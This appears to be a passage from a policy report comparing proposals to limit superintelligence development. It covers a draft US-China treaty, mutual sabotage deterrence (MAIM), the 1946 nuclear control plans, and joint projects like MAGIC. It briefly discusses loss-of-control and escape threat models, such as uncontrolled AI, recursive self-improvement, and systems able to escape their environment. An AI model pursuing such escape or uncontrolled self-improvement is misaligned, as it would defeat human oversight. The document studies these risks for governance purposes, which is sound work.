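Under a treaty, the leading country would give up its lead and its rival would give up the hope of catching up. Before the September summit, Trump said he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and claimed that China agreed, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. At a panel reported by VOA, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes talks on cooperation harder.

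MIRI answers that neither country would benefit from winning. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, which give their owner an advantage over its enemies. A superintelligence that nobody could control would kill its owner too. In the earlier deterrence formula, the gain G from cheating would then be negative, so each country would have reason to comply even without a penalty.

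But this holds only for a government that believes it would lose control of its superintelligence. If it thinks it can keep control, G is enormous and no penalty will deter it. According to the draft, a 10 percent chance of human extinction should be enough to persuade leaders to stop. A government might still accept that risk if it expected its rival to go ahead anyway. Verification is meant to remove that fear, but it can do so only if it works against a state that hides its chips.

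China would have its own reasons to be cautious. Under the draft, it would need American consent to import any chipmaking machines, and the research limits would bar it from developing better machines and chips. This could make its dependence on foreign suppliers permanent. Both countries could also keep running their existing models, so the United States would keep whatever lead its models had when the freeze began. China might object to a treaty that kept it in second place, as it does in nuclear arms talks.

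In return, China would get easier access to chips from other members, inspectors in American data centres and the same veto as the United States. Few international bodies offer China as much. Whether this is a good deal for China depends on how soon it expects to catch up without an agreement.

For other countries, the United States and China agreeing may be a bigger worry than their rivalry, because the two could amend the treaty for everyone. Other members could propose changes, take part in debates when invited and attend a review conference every three years, but they could not vote. A member that objected could leave only by giving up its large clusters. The technical body could also exempt activities it considered safe from the 10^24 limit. The United States and China could each veto an exemption, but other countries could not block one that both accepted.

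The commentary compares the council to the IAEA's Board of Governors, but that board is much larger and decides by majority. A better defence is that a two-member council can act quickly, and that any limit without these two countries would fail. The draft allows the council to admit more members but does not require it, and each new member would also have a veto.

### The authors' own doubts

Scher and colleagues describe most of the numbers in their draft as guesses. They offer their historical precedents as evidence that governments can agree to such measures, not that the measures would work. In his August 2025 talk about an earlier version, Scher called the research ban one of the plan's weak points. He was not sure that its "kitchen sink approach" of interviews, auditors and intelligence work would succeed. He also worried that the United States and China might each set aside some chips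 before inspectors arrived and assign a few top scientists to a secret project.

He was also concerned about timing. Inspectors can keep track of a few thousand researchers, but once AI systems do most of the research, they would also have to check what existing models are being used for. The draft focuses on stopping new training. It says that existing models did not clearly seem able to advance superintelligence by themselves, but this referred to the models of August 2025. A treaty that started later might also need to control how AI is used, which, according to the draft, would probably require more invasive measures.

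### How far diplomacy has come

Scher and colleagues wrote that the political will for their agreement did not exist, and outlined stages towards it. In the first stage, the leaders of the United States and China would jointly rule out certain uses of AI and promise not to be the first to use it in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Next, they would set up secure communication channels, exchange yearly lists of powerful systems and data centres, and give notice of large training runs. They would negotiate the training ban and test ways to verify it only in the third stage.

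The two governments agreed to something much more modest in September 2026. The White House fact sheet, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), describes the Super Intelligence Dialogue as a way "to exchange views on risks and benefits". It also records an agreement to establish a channel for incidents, but does not define an incident.

Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. For the channel to work, both governments would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. McGuire thought the September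 results might already be close to the most that current relations allow.

Trump and Xi met again for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, the details of the channel were still unsettled that day. China's official news agency reported that Xi had called for closer coordination to prevent AI risks and keep the technology under human control. Trump told the wider summit that the United States opposed "globalist regulation" of superintelligence and would not allow it.

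The closest thing to a new limit was the understanding on military decisions, which appears in no written statement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Treasury Secretary as saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Neither government has published a definition of a major action. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, China's written account mentions a plan for a stable relationship between the two countries but does not mention AI chips. American officials had tightened the rules on those chips three days earlier.

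If both governments put the military understanding in writing, it would belong to the first of MIRI's stages. The incident channel would belong to the second once it works. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. A modest next step would be for each government to notify the other before large training runs. This would not limit anyone's AI, but they would have to agree on how many FLOP count as a large run, and each would learn about the other's biggest projects before anything went wrong.

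## Deterrence by threat of sabotage, without a treaty

Without a treaty, the United States and China could each still threaten to sabotage the other's most dangerous AI projects. This threat is central to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper calls the standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

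The idea of attacking data centres predates MAIM. In 2023 MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, called for an international ban on advanced AI development whose members would be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike, according to MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). MAIM has no ban or members, and each state decides for itself when to sabotage a rival, so the design pools none of the eight enforcement powers.

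### The argument

The case for MAIM has four premises:

1. A state close to a decisive lead in AI threatens its rivals' survival.
2. The rivals can see the lead coming in time to act.
3. They can disable the project at a cost they are willing to pay.
4. Knowing this, no state will try for such a lead.

Hendrycks and his co-authors believe that the great powers are already in roughly this position. They also recommend that these powers make it more stable by telling rivals what would provoke an attack and by agreeing on an escalation ladder that starts with mild, covert measures. The prediction and the recommendation are separate claims, since sabotage could be likely and still be a bad way to enforce a limit, but critics have often attacked them as one.

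### How dangerous a lead would be

A government with the only superintelligence might develop new weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and perhaps disable its rivals' nuclear forces. Russia would not believe an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully. If the government lost control of the AI, its allies would be in danger too. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the most likely route to such a lead is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors.

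In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that the lead would be so large. In 2025, China was about six months behind the United States and could probably have stolen a leading American model. Nuclear powers could also protect their arsenals against AI-enabled attacks. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so that no single moment would let one country dominate the rest. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a gap of a few months could become enormous once AI systems do research much faster than people can.

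Deterrence depends on whether governments believe a rival's superintelligence could defeat them decisively, whether or not they are right. Mazarr says most reports on official Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition, with no decisive defeat approaching. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) says policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make preventive war less likely but also give a racing state little reason to fear sabotage.

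### What would trigger an attack

Hendrycks and Khoja offer the intelligence recursion as a red line, a step that would provoke sabotage. It is hard to tell when a country has crossed this line because AI systems take over research gradually. A state can also keep each advance too small to justify an attack, a tactic known as salami slicing. MIRI adds that a model built to be good at programming will probably also be better at AI research, even if its developers didn't intend that.

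Proponents reply that deterrence can work without precise red lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said how destructive an attack would have to be, and no rival has tested them. However, ambiguous red lines are harder to tolerate for AI, because recursive self-improvement could take place inside a data centre that looked unchanged from outside, whereas everyone would notice a power grid failure.

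AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes how hard it is to tell from outside how far a rival has got. Spies can look for chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter more. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that needed much less infrastructure than competing American models. The United States might also see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and wrongly conclude that it was racing for superintelligence.

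Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms if real bids for dominance were rare. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance in a given year that a rival is close to a decisive lead, and that intelligence services raise the alarm 90 percent of the time if it is and 10 percent of the time if it isn't. Over 1,000 such years, they would raise about 18 correct alarms and 98 false ones, so an alarm would be correct only about 16 percent of the time. A government that attacked after every alarm would usually hit a harmless project.

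A government can safely wait for better evidence only if it will still have time to act on it. MIRI cites concerns that a recursion could move too quickly for rivals to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. A government with a year could begin with mild measures and see whether the rival backed down, but one with two weeks would have to choose at once between a severe attack and none. If the speed is unknown, each side has reason to strike early.

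### Whether rivals could stop a project

Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most AI companies is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A country that tried to protect itself against all this would fall behind in the race while doing so.

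Mazarr and two colleagues at the research organisation RAND think the threat of sabotage is not credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Smaller attacks might only slow a project, since its owner could restore an earlier copy of the model, rebuild, or move the work elsewhere. MIRI reports that in exercises where players acted out an AI race, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects. This slowed both sides but did not stop them, even when the attacks included strikes on data centres. A few exercises are weak evidence, but they do not support the claim that sabotage can stop a determined great power.

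The larger worry is retaliation. In 2018 the first Trump administration said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney argue that China might therefore prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Rendall and colleagues also find it hard to imagine either country going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless activity. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and think leaders might do so again if an intelligence explosion were clearly under way.

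An escalation ladder lets a government avoid starting with the most dangerous step, but it is less useful if the milder steps stop working. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, warns that better defences could make covert sabotage infeasible. Governments would then have only missiles to threaten each other with, which would be far less stable. Distributed training could also remove the most obvious targets by making large data centres unnecessary.

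Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most of the dangers critics describe come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They consider a bid for total dominance close to an act of war and expect other governments to come to see it that way. This is a fair reply to critics who compare MAIM with a peaceful race, but it is less persuasive against a proposal to avoid the race by limiting chips before anyone is near superintelligence.

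### Osirak and Stuxnet

Two attacks on nuclear programmes give some idea of what sabotage achieves, and for how long. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for a bomb. Iraq never rebuilt the reactor.

But Iraq turned to enriching uranium in secret. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that Iraq's nuclear programme had lacked direction before the attack, and that the attack led Saddam Hussein to commit to a covert weapons programme. The nuclear staff grew from a few hundred to several thousand over the next decade.

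Defenders of the strike point out that Iraq had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Nobody knows whether it would have had one if Osirak had survived, since the reactor was open to international inspection and not well suited to making plutonium. The strike clearly closed one route to a bomb and pushed Iraq onto another that was harder to detect.

Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant in 2009 and 2010. MIRI estimates that the worm affected about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have hit. Iran replaced the broken machines and went on enriching uranium. Estimates of the delay range from a few months to about two years. The attack did not lead to war, which supports the case for starting with covert measures, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

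AI projects might take longer to recover from sabotage than Iran did, because advanced chips come from so few suppliers. A country that lost its data centres and could not buy more chips might be unable to compete for years. China and the United States are the least vulnerable to losing access to chips, since China has its own chip industry and American firms are involved at most stages of the supply chain.

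An attack can also make the next violation harder to find, as it did in Iraq and, after the 2025 bombing, in Iran. A government that had lost its largest data centre would have good reason to spread the replacement chips among small, unmarked buildings.

### Whether the threat would deter anyone

Nuclear deterrence works by retaliation. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares a nuclear standoff with a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most mental work. Let π be the chance that a nuclear first strike disarms the enemy, D the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I the cost of launching the strike. A first strike is worthwhile only if the prize V is large enough:

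V > (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

If I = 1 and D = 100, a strike with a 90 percent chance of success is worthwhile when the prize exceeds about 12. With a 10 percent chance, the prize has to exceed 910. Submarines and hidden missiles keep the chance of success low, so neither side attacks.

In the paper's model of an AI race, the winner dominates the loser in every field, so the loser has no comparable second strike. Any deterrent must therefore act before the race ends. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this and say that MAIM relies on preventing a rival's success, not on retaliating afterwards. But the data centres belong to nuclear powers, so the saboteur still has to worry about retaliation.

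Threatening only to stop a project may also be too weak a deterrent. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues observed that a state loses much the same thing whether it gives up its programme voluntarily or has it sabotaged, so a state that races instead of complying risks mainly the money it has spent. Under the deterrence condition used earlier, if success is worth 100 and the lost investment 10, rivals must have a better than 91 percent chance of detecting and stopping the project. If they could also impose penalties that raised the total loss to 100, a 50 percent chance would be enough. For this reason, MIRI expects that the threat would have to extend to targets unrelated to AI, which would bring it much closer to a threat of war.

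Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage is useful even if it fails to deter, because it slows the racing state, forces it to spend money on defences, and gives it a chance to show whether it will negotiate. This is plausible, but a limit on AI has to prevent the forbidden result, and a delay helps only if governments use the time.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates a chance of about 25 percent that China would sabotage a leading American AI effort and the United States would back down. He gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China does expect this, he sees a 60 percent chance that it will delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. These are one researcher's judgements, but even if each were 80 percent,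 the combined probability would be only 51 percent.

### Small states under a balance of threats

A small state could gain from a standoff in which neither great power dared to seek world domination, and it would not have to sign anything or admit inspectors. But it would have no say in which projects counted as dangerous, and it could not threaten a great power that pursued one.

A small state could also become a target. If an American company trained a suspicious model in a data centre there, China could attack it with less risk than attacking one in the United States. Under MAIM, the host state would have no body to complain to and none of the safeguards that MIRI's draft treaty attaches to the use of force. *Superintelligence Strategy* also proposes keeping advanced chips from rogue actors, including small pariah states, so some governments would face a supplier cartel as well.

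A state's main protection in this system is its ability to retaliate. Russia is far behind in AI but has a large nuclear arsenal, so others would hesitate to attack it. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that such a country might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. A pact between the United States and China would not remove that danger.

### An alternative to inspection?

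Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the threat of sabotage would give governments leverage to demand inspections, so they would not have to rely on spies. MIRI calls this circular. A government needs to know that a rival has crossed the red line before it can credibly threaten to attack, but it may need inspectors to find out.

The problem is not completely circular, because spies can find some projects without help. A government that knew of one large data centre could offer to leave it alone in return for access. Still, neither side in this debate treats sabotage as a lasting substitute for inspection. Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM needs no treaty in its minimal form, but that more stable forms include verification and enforcement. Delaney thinks the standoff's durability will depend crucially on verification, since a government that can't tell whether its rival is complying has reason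 to break out first.

Relying on sabotage also means keeping AI projects easy to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to harden them in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Delaney notes that supporters of MAIM might oppose the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals could monitor the projects. But a company that leaves its models open to Chinese or American spies may leave them open to criminals too. Inspectors can check a data centre without its owner having to leave it undefended.

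MIRI would instead draw the red line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Inspectors and satellites can monitor both, and governments would have more time to respond to a violation. Such a line would also rule out some useful AI. It would make an attack easier to justify, because governments could point to a forbidden factory instead of guessing what a model might soon be able to do.

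Mazarr proposes that the United States and China invest in intelligence and resilience and formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also argues for making the AI industry better able to withstand disruption. These proposals could make war less likely, but they would not stop anyone from training a forbidden model. Some of Mazarr's measures would make a limit harder to enforce, because hiding and dispersing data centres to protect them from attack also makes them harder for inspectors to find.

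## World authorities and single joint projects

Deterrence by sabotage leaves states and companies in control of dangerous AI projects. The designs that require the most global coordination would instead give these projects to a common body that owns the facilities, and forbid everyone else to run them. The United States proposed an authority of this kind for nuclear energy in 1946, when no other country had the bomb.

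### The Acheson-Lilienthal report

Early that year Dean Acheson, the second-ranking official in the US State Department, led a study of how countries could jointly control nuclear energy. He relied on consultants including David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power agency, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. According to Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the consultants first considered a treaty against the bomb, policed by inspectors, and unanimously concluded that it offered "no prospect of security".

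A government could use a uranium mine or a reactor for either power or bombs, so inspectors would have to judge its intentions. A single plant for enriching uranium by gas diffusion would need about 300 inspectors. Inspectors would also have to keep track of scientists and probably students. The consultants doubted that good experts would take such dreary work. They also thought an agency that did no research would fail to recognise new ways of making a bomb. Above all, each country's suspicion that others were cheating would give it a reason to cheat too.

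The Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and thorium mines, run every plant that made bomb material, and do all research on nuclear explosives. Countries could keep other research and the safer kinds of power reactor, under licence. If anyone else opened a mine, that alone would be a "red light", and inspectors would no longer have to prove what the uranium was for. In the breakout condition, this would shorten both the time to detect a violation and the time governments spent arguing about it.

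The division into safe and dangerous activities was less reliable than the consultants thought. They expected the authority to supply "denatured" fuel, which nobody could use in a weapon. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that such fuel is technically impossible. The authority would therefore have had to watch national reactors much more closely, or take them over as well.

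### The Baruch Plan

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch reduced the authority's role in mining and added a demand for punishment. In his speech of 14 June, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he called for swift and certain penalties for offences that included possessing a bomb, separating material for one, seizing the authority's plants and running a dangerous project without its licence. Under his plan, no member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator.

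His reason was the short breakout time. A country that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, and Baruch thought this left no time for long debates. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only after the control system was working.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with the opposite order. OSTI's *International control* recounts that he wanted a treaty banning nuclear weapons first and compliance checks afterwards. Countries would destroy their bombs within three months, punish violations under their own laws and keep the veto.

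At the UN Security Council's *Hundred and sixth meeting* (1947), Gromyko called the American plan one-sided and said it was meant to preserve an American monopoly. He said it put off the ban indefinitely while the United States kept making bombs and using them to pressure other countries. He also objected to an authority that could own and manage nuclear plants, and argued that abolishing the veto on punishments assumed the great powers were the likely violators.

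The two sides were closer on routine inspection. Kihss (1946) reports in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* that Gromyko accepted that inspectors could decide by majority. The commission approved the American plan on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan still needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, so the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* treats the Soviet abstention as the end of the plan.

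### Who gives up what first

The United States and the Soviet Union each wanted the other to make the first concession that couldn't be taken back. Baruch's plan began with a survey of uranium, which would have revealed Soviet resources before the United States gave up anything. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could have stopped after the survey and lost little.

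In an invented example, the Soviet Union gains 20 if the agreement reaches its final stage and loses 10 if the Americans stop after the survey. It should begin only if it thinks the chance of completion is above one third (10/30). Gromyko's order of steps would have given the Americans the same gamble, since they would have destroyed their bombs before anyone could check for Soviet ones.

The veto attracted more attention than it deserved. Henry Wallace, the US Secretary of Commerce, pointed out in 1946 that if a country broke the treaty, the others would be free to act against it, including by going to war. Punishing a great power would have been just as dangerous without the veto, even if a vote could then have settled who was in the wrong.

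Better drafting would probably not have saved the plan. By August 1945 Stalin was fully committed to building a bomb, and he did not want foreign inspectors in his country. Many American officials thought the bomb gave them diplomatic power and expected to keep their monopoly for years. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that any one of several causes would have been enough to make the plan fail. The plan is therefore a poor test of whether such an authority could work, but its failure is a fairly good warning about trying to create one while one country is ahead and its rival expects to catch up.

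### What the thinner system let through

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and Britain followed in 1952. The IAEA, which leaves nuclear plants under national control, began work only in 1957. The world's stock of nuclear weapons grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959, and France and China tested bombs in the following five years. The IAEA's more limited system never tried to take weapons away from the great powers, which was the main purpose of the 1946 plans.

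Most countries have accepted inspection of the nuclear plants they own and have not built a bomb. Only nine countries now have one. In 2021 the IAEA had about 280 inspectors for this work worldwide, fewer than Oppenheimer's group wanted for a single diffusion plant. The group was too pessimistic about countries with little desire for a bomb, but closer to the truth about determined governments, since Iraq and North Korea both hid work from inspectors.

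Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible for AI than a single monopoly. The nuclear record supports this. But partial enforcement was good enough for nuclear weapons because the world has so far survived having nine nuclear powers. If a superintelligence built by anyone would threaten everyone, as Scher and colleagues expect, a system that stopped all but nine countries from building one would have failed.

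### MAGIC

The closest AI counterpart to the Atomic Development Authority is the consortium proposed in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), which would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban all other development of advanced AI, share the benefits fairly among themselves, and leave companies free to build narrow AI for particular tasks.

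*Taking control* (2023) adds a global compute cap and some detail about the project. MAGIC's staff would hold security clearances and work in closed facilities on an isolated network. They would study how to control very powerful systems, and would develop more advanced ones only after world leaders and experts had judged it safe. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023) provides a draft treaty for the ban. Hausenloy and colleagues do not address whether governments would agree to a ban or what rules would enforce it.

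Those rules would need most of the powers in MIRI's draft treaty, because a simpler check proposed in 1946 doesn't carry over well to AI. Under the Acheson-Lilienthal plan, any private uranium mine would have been a warning sign, since nobody outside the authority would have had a lawful use for one. Companies would still have lawful uses for large data centres under MAGIC. A private data centre could be a warning sign in itself only if the authority owned every large cluster, including those that now run ordinary commercial services.

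A joint project would, however, give governments less reason to cheat. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government gains 100 if its secret AGI project succeeds and loses 20 if it is caught. If complying brings nothing, the chance of detection has to exceed 83 percent (100/120) to deter cheating. Now suppose that each member of MAGIC receives benefits worth 60, which it forfeits if caught cheating. A government that cheats undetected keeps those benefits and still gains 100, but one that is caught now loses 80, so a chance of detection above about 56 percent (100/180) is enough. The effect depends on members trusting that they will get their share.

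Joint ownership also addresses the consultants' worry about ignorant inspectors, because MAGIC's own researchers would recognize new methods. But the project would have the skills and hardware to build what everyone else was forbidden to build. Its members might press it to do so before it was safe, especially if they began to doubt that others were obeying the ban.

### Intelsat for AGI

The research organisation Forethought has studied a version with fewer members and more modest aims. MacAskill (2026), in *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, describes it as work in progress. MacAskill thinks most of the gains would come from the project having a monopoly on developing AGI, in law or in practice, and making it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship.

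MacAskill's model is Intelsat, the international organisation that built and owned the first global satellite communications system. Many authors compare a joint AGI project to the Manhattan Project or to CERN, the European physics laboratory. MacAskill and his colleague Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) that Intelsat is a better guide, because AGI would have mainly commercial uses. They take it as proof that several countries can build a strategically important technology together. It is weaker evidence that such a project can hold a monopoly, since the Soviet Union and its allies founded a rival network, Intersputnik, in 1971.

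In MacAskill's proposal, a small group of democracies would found the project. Each country with more than 1 percent of the investment would have a board seat, and its votes would depend on its ownership share. The United States would run the project day to day. Forethought explains that other countries would have real influence over only a few decisions, which should make the project less bureaucratic and easier for the United States to accept.

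How much influence this gives depends on the size of the majority required. In a hypothetical example, one country has 55 percent of the votes and ten others have 4.5 percent each. If a simple majority decides, the largest member can pass anything alone. If a decision needs two-thirds, the largest member needs three of the others, and any eight of them can block it. The ten together still couldn't pass anything the largest member opposes, so it would have the kind of veto Baruch wanted to abolish.

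The smaller members would also need a way to make the leading country respect their votes. They could stop supplying what the project needs, as the Netherlands could with chipmaking machines, but most of them supply nothing so hard to replace. If most of the hardware were in the United States, an American president could seize it.

China would probably see a project of democracies as the bid for dominance that supporters of mutual sabotage warn about. MacAskill wants non-members to have incentives to cooperate, but a share of the profits may not reassure a government that fears for its survival. Such a project would restrain its own members and perhaps slow the race between them. It would still need one of the other designs to enforce a limit on China.

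### Bostrom's two powers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a more general argument for strong authority. The hypothesis in Bostrom's *The vulnerable world hypothesis* (2019) is that at some level of technology, civilisation will almost certainly be devastated unless the world is governed very differently. General protection would require two powers that governments now lack:

1. Preventive policing strong enough to stop individuals and small groups before they carry out highly illegal acts. Bostrom thinks this is necessary if some technology would let any one of them cause mass destruction.
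2. Global governance strong enough to solve the gravest coordination problems. This is necessary if states would otherwise have vital national interests in breaking ranks.

He says both are needed when innovation is rapid across many fields and many people have widely varying motives. According to The Next Web (2019), he claims only that nobody should be confident the hypothesis is false, not that it is true. A comment on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* quotes him as saying that the reason to create these powers is only about as strong as the hypothesis is probable. The economist Robin Hanson doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018) he warns against relying too much on governance.

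Bostrom's conditions concern protection against unknown technologies in general. A limit on AI covers one technology that, for now, depends on large numbers of rare chips, so inspectors can watch data centres and factories without watching everyone. A dangerous model that anyone could train at home would come much closer to meeting the first condition.

### The case for a world authority and the case against it

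A world authority is attractive because it would apply the limit to every country, but even a strong charter can't make countries join. The Baruch Plan failed because the Soviet Union, the country whose membership mattered most, would not accept it. MAGIC would bind only the states that sign, so members would have to persuade the rest, cut off their supplies or use force.

Using force would mean governing people who never agreed to it. The campaign group ControlAI, in *Cold War to Code War*, cites the failure of the Baruch Plan as evidence that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when doing so would benefit humanity. Supporters can reply that nobody consents to the present situation either. If a company in one country builds an AI that kills people everywhere, the victims abroad had no vote on the project. This is a good argument for restraining the company, but a weaker one for an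 authority in which most of those people would still have no effective vote.

Supporters also expect a single project to end the race, since it would have no competitors. Its members would still compete over where to put the data centres and whose scientists could see the models. That rivalry should be less dangerous than a race between separate projects, because no member could get ahead without taking something from the others.

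Theft, sabotage or a mistake at a single joint project could affect the whole world, and no other laboratory would be working at the same level to notice the mistake. The best reply is that several projects may be riskier. If one accident anywhere is enough to cause a catastrophe, five independent projects with a 5 percent risk each have a combined risk of about 23 percent. A single project would be safer unless the lack of outside checks raised its risk above that.

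Theft is harder to guard against. The Acheson-Lilienthal plan would have spread the authority's plants among countries to maintain a "strategic balance". If one government seized the plants on its territory, other countries would still have theirs, and Baruch estimated that the government would need perhaps a year to make a bomb. Spreading data centres among countries would protect an AI project against losing its hardware, but a government that seized a finished model could use it at once. More sites would also give thieves more places to steal the model from.

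If no country had a veto, the authority could act in time, at least against weaker states, but a country facing a hostile majority would lose the protection a veto gives. If the authority had the only superintelligence, there might be no foreign government strong enough to resist it, and its opponents would have nowhere to flee.

Supporters answer that the alternative may be a superintelligence controlled by one company or one president, a shorter path to tyranny. They can add that the authority need not govern anything else. According to the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), Acheson's committee liked the 1946 plan partly because the agency would control only what was dangerous and leave everyone else as free as possible. But the agency would also have redrawn the line between dangerous and safe activities as technology changed. An AI authority would need to do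 the same as algorithms improved, and could use that need as an excuse to expand.

The danger also depends on how much power AGI would give its owner. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026) includes the possibility that competitors soon catch up and existing governments cope well enough. In that case, an authority would be easier to resist but also less necessary.

If AGI does confer overwhelming power, even a small yearly risk of tyranny matters, because nobody could undo it. With a 1 percent chance each year that someone captures the authority, the total chance is about 39 percent over 50 years and about 5 percent over five. This favours the temporary monopoly MacAskill has in mind over a permanent one, provided that the members can still dissolve the project when its term ends. They may be unable to if the project then has the only AI strong enough to stop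 them.

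## AI treaty proposals ranked by the enforcement powers they require

The proposals that require the most enforcement power do not always set the strictest limits. Some drafts forbid a great deal but give nobody the means to enforce it, while others back a loose limit with an international monopoly. Five proposals that this report has so far mentioned only briefly, or not at all, show how large this mismatch can be.

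### The first draft treaty

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which MAGIC co-author Andrea Miotti also worked on, would ban AI systems that take more than 10^24 FLOP to develop and require regulation of those above 10^21. Its ban is broader than the one in MIRI's draft because it covers possession and use as well as training, so members would have to give up the many existing models above the limit.

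This ban would require few enforcement powers at first, since members would share little more than information. The treaty would take effect after two ratifications. Members would report "large concentrations" of chips, which the draft does not define, and promise to negotiate inspections and an enforcement agency later. If a member suspected someone of building a forbidden system, it would report the case to the UN Security Council. Once created, the agency could change the thresholds.

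The companion paper, *Taking control*, would let MAGIC train models above the limit, but the treaty text has no such exemption. The omission is consistent with the usual argument for a cap, that nobody knows how to control a system of that size, since this would include an international consortium.

### A Narrow Path

*A Narrow Path*, a later plan by Miotti and colleagues, has three phases. In Phase 0, countries pass laws meant to keep anyone from building a superintelligence for 20 years. These would ban AI systems that improve other AI systems or can escape their environment, and require licences for models above a certain size. Phase 1 adds international institutions, so that neither a rogue developer nor rivalry between states can undo the laws. In Phase 2, researchers develop the science for building powerful AI under human control.

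The ban on AI that improves AI applies only to systems "found" by mathematical optimisation, not to software that people write. That exempts most ordinary programs but covers nearly all useful AI today, including ChatGPT. The plan also centralises development, which Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025) describes as sending all frontier AI work through a single international entity.

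Phase 0 relies on national regulators independent enough from politicians to stop training runs, revoke licences and even dissolve companies. A critic who looked for ways the plan could fail thought this unrealistic for China. Chinese regulators come under pressure from the central government, local governments and favoured companies, and might overlook a small breach at first and a large one later.

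Local officials are another weak point. The central government rewards them for growth, and a leading AI company brings growth and prestige. During the campaign against air pollution that began in 2013, officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors until the central government sent its own inspectors. AI companies could also train several models below the threshold and then merge them. And as China learns to make its own chips, it will have less to lose by leaving the treaty. *A Narrow Path* addresses this danger only in Phase 1.

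The critic suggests copying the arrangement in China's civil nuclear industry, where IAEA inspectors work alongside Chinese agencies that are competent but not independent. China might also value access to advanced chips and senior posts in the joint project.

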